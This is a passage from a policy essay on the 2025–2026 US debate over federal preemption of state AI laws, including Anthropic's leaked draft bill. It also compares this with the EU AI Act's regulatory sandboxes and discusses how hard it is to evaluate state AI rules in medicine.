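The dispute over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, began with a proposal that could have blocked enforcement of laws like these. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific regulation for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again with that year's defense bill and failed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) recounts both defeats.

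President Trump then bypassed Congress with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the burdensome ones, and it threatened some of the affected states' federal broadband money. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

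The order could not repeal state laws. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override state law, and an agency can override it only with power that Congress has given it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order, arguing that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

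The administration went back to Congress in March 2026 with a framework narrower than the moratorium. It asked lawmakers to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but keep states' general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, along with their control over their own use of AI in policing and schools (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had led the 2025 effort to strip out the moratorium, offered her own draft, which would replace state laws with federal standards on children's safety and copyright. She blamed a "patchwork of state laws" for hindering innovation (IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*). Her change of side makes sense if she objected in 2025 to removing state protections without replacing them.

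Four later proposals differ mainly in which state laws they would displace.

| Proposal in 2026 | State laws displaced | State laws kept |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House discussion draft, June | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on using or deploying AI |
| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July | Laws governing the most advanced ("frontier") AI | Child safety and other laws |
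| Senate negotiators' draft, reported in September | State AI laws; no text published at the time | Not known at the time |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October | Frontier AI laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Child safety and civil rights laws |

The June draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed some of the state laws the draft would preempt, including a California requirement that developers, from startups to the largest companies, publish summaries of their training data. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the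 draft's wording could also preempt three state laws on frontier developers.

Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessment, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill's summary lists avoiding a regulatory patchwork as one of its purposes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

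Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized Reuters' reporting that the draft would override state AI laws and noted that there was still a dispute over who should run the safety tests.

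Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the draft AI safety bill that Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

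*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found that the bill's preemption of state law was mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act's. Both would displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which govern frontier AI. But Anthropic's text would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He added that the draft had gone to a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced and criticized in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

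Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

The clinical laws would probably survive the two House bills and Anthropic's draft, because those laws regulate how professionals and insurers use AI. The 2025 moratorium would have put at least the Illinois ban in doubt. But the line between development and use isn't always clear. If a state forbids AI to act as a therapist, a company can comply by making its chatbot refuse such conversations in that state, which means changing the product.

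### The best case on each side

The argument for one national standard is strongest for the development of large models. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a state that regulates training in effect regulates it for people who cannot vote there. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security and foreign policy, and states have no intelligence services to tell them which models a foreign government might steal. If fifty legislatures each required a slightly different safety report, engineers would spend time on formatting that they could spend on safety.

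Much less of this applies to medicine. A clinic operates in one state and must already know that state's licensing rules, so a rule on AI messages adds little to what its managers must look up. Companies that treat patients by video across the country are the exception, and they are in a similar position to lawyers with cases in many districts.

Defenders of state laws can point out that Congress has debated preemption since 2025 without enacting a federal substitute. If Congress displaced state rules before writing federal ones, people would have neither in the meantime. A federal law might also become outdated. Hashim noted that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, said that if Congress preempts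 many state laws, it should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time".

LawAI, a legal research institute, took a middle position. It called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. This position seems right because the case for uniformity depends on what a law regulates, and a general rule for or against state AI laws does not account for that.

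Neither side has good evidence about how much of a burden state AI laws impose. Supporters of preemption often cite the number of AI bills in state legislatures, which the White House put at more than 1,000 when it announced the December order. Most bills never become law, and many of those that do cover subjects such as election deepfakes and place no duty on most developers. Like the trackers of court AI rules, the count lumps together very different things.

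The best-known dollar figure concerns privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors a single federal privacy law, estimated that fifty state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. The estimate assumed that every state would pass such a law, and most had not. It cannot be applied to AI laws, which impose different requirements on fewer companies.

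The relevant burden in the argument over a national standard is the extra work created by differences between state laws. Suppose a company operates in 30 states, each with an AI law that would take 200 hours to comply with on its own. If four-fifths of the work is the same everywhere, the company needs 200 hours for the first state and 40 for each of the others, or 1,360 in all. A single national rule with the same content would take 200 hours, so the differences add 1,160. Multiplying 200 hours by 30 states gives 6,000, about five times the extra work. The actual figure depends on how much the state laws overlap, which no one seems to have measured.

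State laws on frontier AI may largely overlap with what companies already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills with the European Union's AI law and with companies' voluntary commitments through June 2026. The strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law. If companies already do what the laws require, the laws add little burden, but they also add little protection, except against a company that would otherwise abandon its commitments.

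Defenders of state laws have no better figures. They can name people whom AI products have harmed, but they cannot say how many injuries a given law prevented. CSIS calls the states laboratories of democracy and thinks their attempts could be a blueprint for Congress. But its evidence shows only which bills could pass a legislature, and a bill can pass because it changes nothing. Unlike the children's insurance programs that Volden studied, the states' AI laws have no measured success for Congress to copy. The debate lacks even a survey like the one the Federal Judicial Center conducted of lawyers in 1997.

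### Europe's national sandboxes

The European Union started with a common rule. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states and leaves them little room to add requirements on the subjects it covers. The Act also requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, which the state may run alone or with other countries.

Utah agrees not to enforce a rule that stands in a company's way, but in a European sandbox the Act's main requirements still apply. A national authority helps the company meet them while it develops and tests its system. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines under the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it injures. This helps a company that doesn't know how to comply, but not one that wants to show a requirement is unnecessary, which was the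 purpose of Doctronic's agreement.

The reporting duties are better than anything in the American court rules. A company leaves the sandbox with an exit report on what it did and what the authority learned. Each national authority must report to the European Commission's AI Office and to a board of member states one year after its sandbox opens and annually after that. These annual reports must cover incidents and lessons and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. The authorities must publish them at least in summary. The reports would reach the officials who can propose amendments, much as RAND's study reached the Judicial Conference.

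The rules on high-risk uses, which include pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and the rules on AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The deadline for opening the national sandboxes, originally August 2, 2026, also appears to have moved back a year.

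On those dates, a country that opens its sandbox at the deadline will file its first report in August 2028, eight months after the first high-risk rules take effect. The sandboxes can help Europe correct its rules but will come too late to shape the first version. The U.S. civil rules committee made a similar mistake in 1993 when it did not wait for RAND's findings.

The sandboxes also do not provide a fair comparison. Companies apply to join, and those that do are probably more willing than others to work with a regulator. Twenty-seven authorities may also record different information. To address this, the Act has the Commission set common arrangements for the sandboxes, but these will not provide a control group.

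### What the courts can teach medicine and AI law

A written rule may not describe practice. In the 1990s, pilot court districts adopted case tracks and barely used them. Similarly, sorting clinics by state law would not show whether doctors in California read the messages they approve. The electronic records of a few dozen clinics would be better evidence than the statute, because they would show how long each message stayed open on a doctor's screen.

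Detection poses the same problem. Illinois will learn of unlawful AI therapy mainly through complaints, which may rise if regulators advertise the ban, even as the practice declines.

Preemption probably won't remove all the variation, just as a single local rule did not in the Middle District of Georgia. If Congress overrode states' AI laws but left their general laws in place, as the White House proposes, state attorneys general could still sue AI companies under consumer protection law, and medical boards could still discipline doctors for careless use of software. Companies would then have to infer their duties from fifty sets of lawsuits and disciplinary rulings, which are harder to look up than a statute. A federal law could limit this only by restricting how states apply general laws to AI, which would remove protections that have nothing to do with the technology.

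But comparing states is much harder than comparing courts. Federal courts belong to one judiciary, keep similar electronic dockets, and receive much the same kinds of filings. A citation to an invented case is an error in any of them, and software can find it. An error in an AI-written message to a patient may show up months later as an emergency visit to a different hospital, whose records privacy law protects. Even then, a reviewer has to judge whether the message or the disease caused the visit.

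Studying more patients does not separate the effect of a state's law from the effects of other events there in the same year. A new insurance contract or a hospital merger, for example, can change the figures for millions of people at once. The design effect is much larger in a study of one state's law than in a study of judges, because everyone in the state shares the same treatment and the same local events.

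One state's rules for AI products can also change what companies do in other states. A company that must add disclaimers to its messages in California may find it simplest to add them everywhere. Patients in Nevada would then get them too, and a comparison of the two states would find no difference even if the disclaimers worked. Court rules spread less, because lawyers carry their habits only to the districts where they practice.

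Nobody can assign states to groups as the Judicial Conference assigned districts in the 1990s. Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law, though it can pay states to take part in a study. State statutes are therefore unlikely to have the random start dates that would work for a court rule.

Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, can change its own payment rules in some places and not in others, which no institution in the courts can do. In 2016 it randomly selected metropolitan areas to test a new way of paying for hip and knee replacements, so researchers could compare areas without the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. It could test a rule on AI-written messages or AI-assisted refusals in the same way, without a legislature's approval.

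In January 2026 Medicare started a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, with clinicians making the final decision to refuse. Researchers could compare results before and after the start date, and with those in other states, though Medicare did not choose the six at random. The companies earn a share of the money that refusals save, so a useful evaluation would have to measure the health of patients whose requests were refused as well as spending.
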